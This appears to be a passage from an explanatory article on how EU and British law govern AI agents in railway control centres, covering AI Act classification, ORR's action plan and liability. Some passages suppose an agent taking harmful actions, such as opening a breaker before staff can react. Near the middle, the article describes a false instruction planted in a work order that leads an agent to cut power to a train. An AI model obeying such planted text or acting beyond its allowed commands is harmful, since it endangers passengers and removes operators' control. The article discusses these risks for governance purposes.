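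A 2015 amendment added design targets for technical systems. A failure that could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths may occur at most 10⁻⁹ times per hour. The limit is 10⁻⁷ if the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one. The word "directly" matters a great deal for an agent, because other systems may catch its errors. A request for a conflicting route causes an accident only if the interlocking also fails. But there may be no other safeguard against a radio message telling a driver to pass a red signal, and no agent could demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ on its own.

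The danger of stranding passengers in a tunnel is greatest on metros, but the EU's rail safety and interoperability directives exclude them, so national law determines what a metro operator has to prove.

### The AI Act leaves railways to railway law

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, concern "high-risk" systems, which need risk management, event logs, human oversight and suitable accuracy. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that needs outside assessment under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I. Directive 2016/797 on rail interoperability is listed in Section B of that annex, and very little of the Act applies to systems covered by Section B laws.

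The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, amended Article 2(2) of the AI Act. For high-risk systems under Section B, the only provisions that now apply are the classification rule, an article on real-world testing, and Articles 102 to 112, which mainly amend other laws and contain final provisions. The rules on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new systems, apply only once the high-risk requirements have become part of rail law. The Act's duties for high-risk systems therefore do not bind a railway's supplier directly.

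The AI Act's high-risk requirements are meant to reach railways through railway legislation. According to DATUREX's *Art. 106 AI Act*, the European Commission must take these requirements into account when it adopts certain future rail acts on AI safety components. That article has applied since 27 July 2026, but it places a duty on the Commission, so railways and suppliers will notice a difference only when new technical rules for rail appear.

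Whether an agent would count as a safety component depends on what it can do. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give a clear railway example of a safety component, which is AI on a train that monitors speed limits and prevents collisions. A route-setting agent is instead meant to improve punctuality. Under the amended Act, AI used solely for efficiency or automation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. In the draft's gas boiler example, AI that improves combustion is a safety component if an error could produce carbon monoxide, but AI that only plans heating times is not. By this reasoning, there is a fair argument that the definition excludes an agent that can only request routes from the interlocking, but not one that authorises drivers to pass red signals.

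Oddly, a high-risk rail system is exempt from the Act's general duty to support staff in learning about AI, because Article 2(2) does not list that duty. The duty still applies to an agent that is not high-risk.

An AI system can also be high-risk under Annex III, which covers safety components in critical infrastructure, including road traffic and the supply of electricity, but not rail. In the European Commission's draft, AI that adjusts traffic lights to the traffic is high-risk if a designated critical entity operates it. The draft gives no equivalent for AI that sets railway routes.

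Traction power probably falls outside the electricity supply category if a railway only passes electricity on to its trains, because the draft limits that category to electricity companies, such as grid operators and producers, that a member state has designated as critical. A railway with its own power company might be covered. For main-line railways, the power supply is also a subsystem under the interoperability directive, which is listed in Section B.

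Even within the category, it is hard to tell which systems are high-risk. The draft classifies AI that detects anomalies in a power grid and supports shutdown decisions as high-risk, but it excludes a similar system because that system only gives a human operator more information. Yet elsewhere it states that human involvement doesn't change whether a system's purpose falls within a listed use. The draft is clear, however, that a provider cannot avoid the classification by splitting a high-risk task among several linked agents, because it assesses them as one system.

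The draft guidelines date from May and describe Article 2(2) as it was before the July amendment. The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company. The high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

Until then, the new article on real-world testing may matter more to railways. It lets member states permit trials of high-risk AI covered by Section B. To do so, a state must adopt a framework and notify the Commission, and the developer must agree a test plan with the responsible authority. The trial has to comply with rail law, but rail law must not obstruct the testing "to the extent necessary". It's unclear what a safety authority should do if its ordinary approval process takes longer than the developer wants. The safest reading is that the authority can still refuse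 a dangerous trial, since every framework must ensure a high level of protection.

### Britain's action plan

Britain also applies existing railway law to AI. The Office of Rail and Road's *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026) states that ORR's role is to make sure that the use of AI in regulated activities can be governed and audited, not to regulate AI itself. ORR published the plan on 29 May, after three ministers asked how the regulator would enable safe innovation. Four of the plan's six actions could affect an agent in a control centre.

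| Action | Due |
|---|---|
| Publish a Digital Safety Strategy and a chapter on the risks of digital systems | September 2026 |
| Update guidance on how safety law and the common safety method apply to AI | December 2026 |
| Report on the use of AI in the approval of trains and infrastructure | March 2027 |
| Report on new approaches to regulation, possibly including sandboxes | March 2027 |

The other two concern ORR's own data analysis and access to data. The approval report will mainly cover AI used as an assistant, for example when an applicant uses it to produce evidence of compliance. ORR also plans to follow trials in timetabling and network operations run by GBRX, a technology body for Britain's railway. A control-centre agent may first appear in those trials.

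In *Regulator sets action plan for safe adoption of AI in rail* (2026), ORR promised to publish the digital safety documents by the end of September. It does not appear to have done so. The documents are not in the list of ORR's news from 14 August to 1 October that is printed below *ORR announces lower investment fees for third parties and investors*.

The delay matters because many companies don't know about the standards and guidance that already exist, according to ORR, which cites a review of Britain's main rail safety regulations (ROGS). ORR's brief for the strategy also raises concerns beyond collisions. Besides the lost speed restrictions on the Cambrian line, it cites an incident in August 2019 in which several power stations tripped and the frequency of the electricity supply dropped briefly. Safety systems reacted, and 31 trains were stranded. An agent that checked its commands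 only for collision risk would miss this kind of harm.

An agent connected to outside networks would involve the Department for Transport as well as ORR, because the department, not ORR, enforces the cybersecurity rules for railways. If somebody planted a false instruction in a work order and the agent then cut the power to a train, both would have reason to investigate.

### Who answers for an agent's command

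An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot hold a safety certificate, pay a fine or stand trial. Under the EU's rail safety directive, each infrastructure manager and train operator is responsible for operating its part of the railway safely and for controlling the risks from the products and services it buys. Britain's regulations follow the same principle. ORR expects companies to include AI in their safety management systems and to handle its risks like any others. If an agent in a control centre sends a harmful command, the company that runs the centre therefore has to answer for it first.

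The penalty can be large even when nobody dies. In August 2026 a court fined Network Rail £1.2 million after a station wall at Rugby collapsed and seriously injured a man. The company had pleaded guilty to an offence under Britain's general health and safety law. A company probably could not defend itself against such a charge by blaming an AI agent.

The supplier may also be liable. A new EU directive on product liability explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured passenger will be able to claim compensation for harm caused by a defective AI system without proving that its maker was negligent. The supplier might reply that the railway let the agent use commands it was not designed to use, or delayed an update. The contract should therefore specify which commands the agent may send, who approves a new version of the model, and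 who keeps the records.

Individual employees can also come under investigation, as at Urda. Investigating a controller is reasonable if they had the facts and enough time to act on them. It makes little sense if the agent opened a breaker before anyone could react, and making a controller formally responsible for such a command would not make the command safer. For each type of command, the railway should name the person who decided that the agent could send it without approval.

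Richard Hines, Britain's chief inspector of railways, warned in July 2026 that reform must not blur who is responsible for keeping people safe, according to *Rail industry must maintain safety standards through reform, says ORR*. He was talking about the creation of Great British Railways, but an AI agent could blur responsibility similarly. One company might train the model, another turn it into a railway product, and a third connect it to the control centre. If the first company later changes the model, the railway needs to know before the new version sends any commands.
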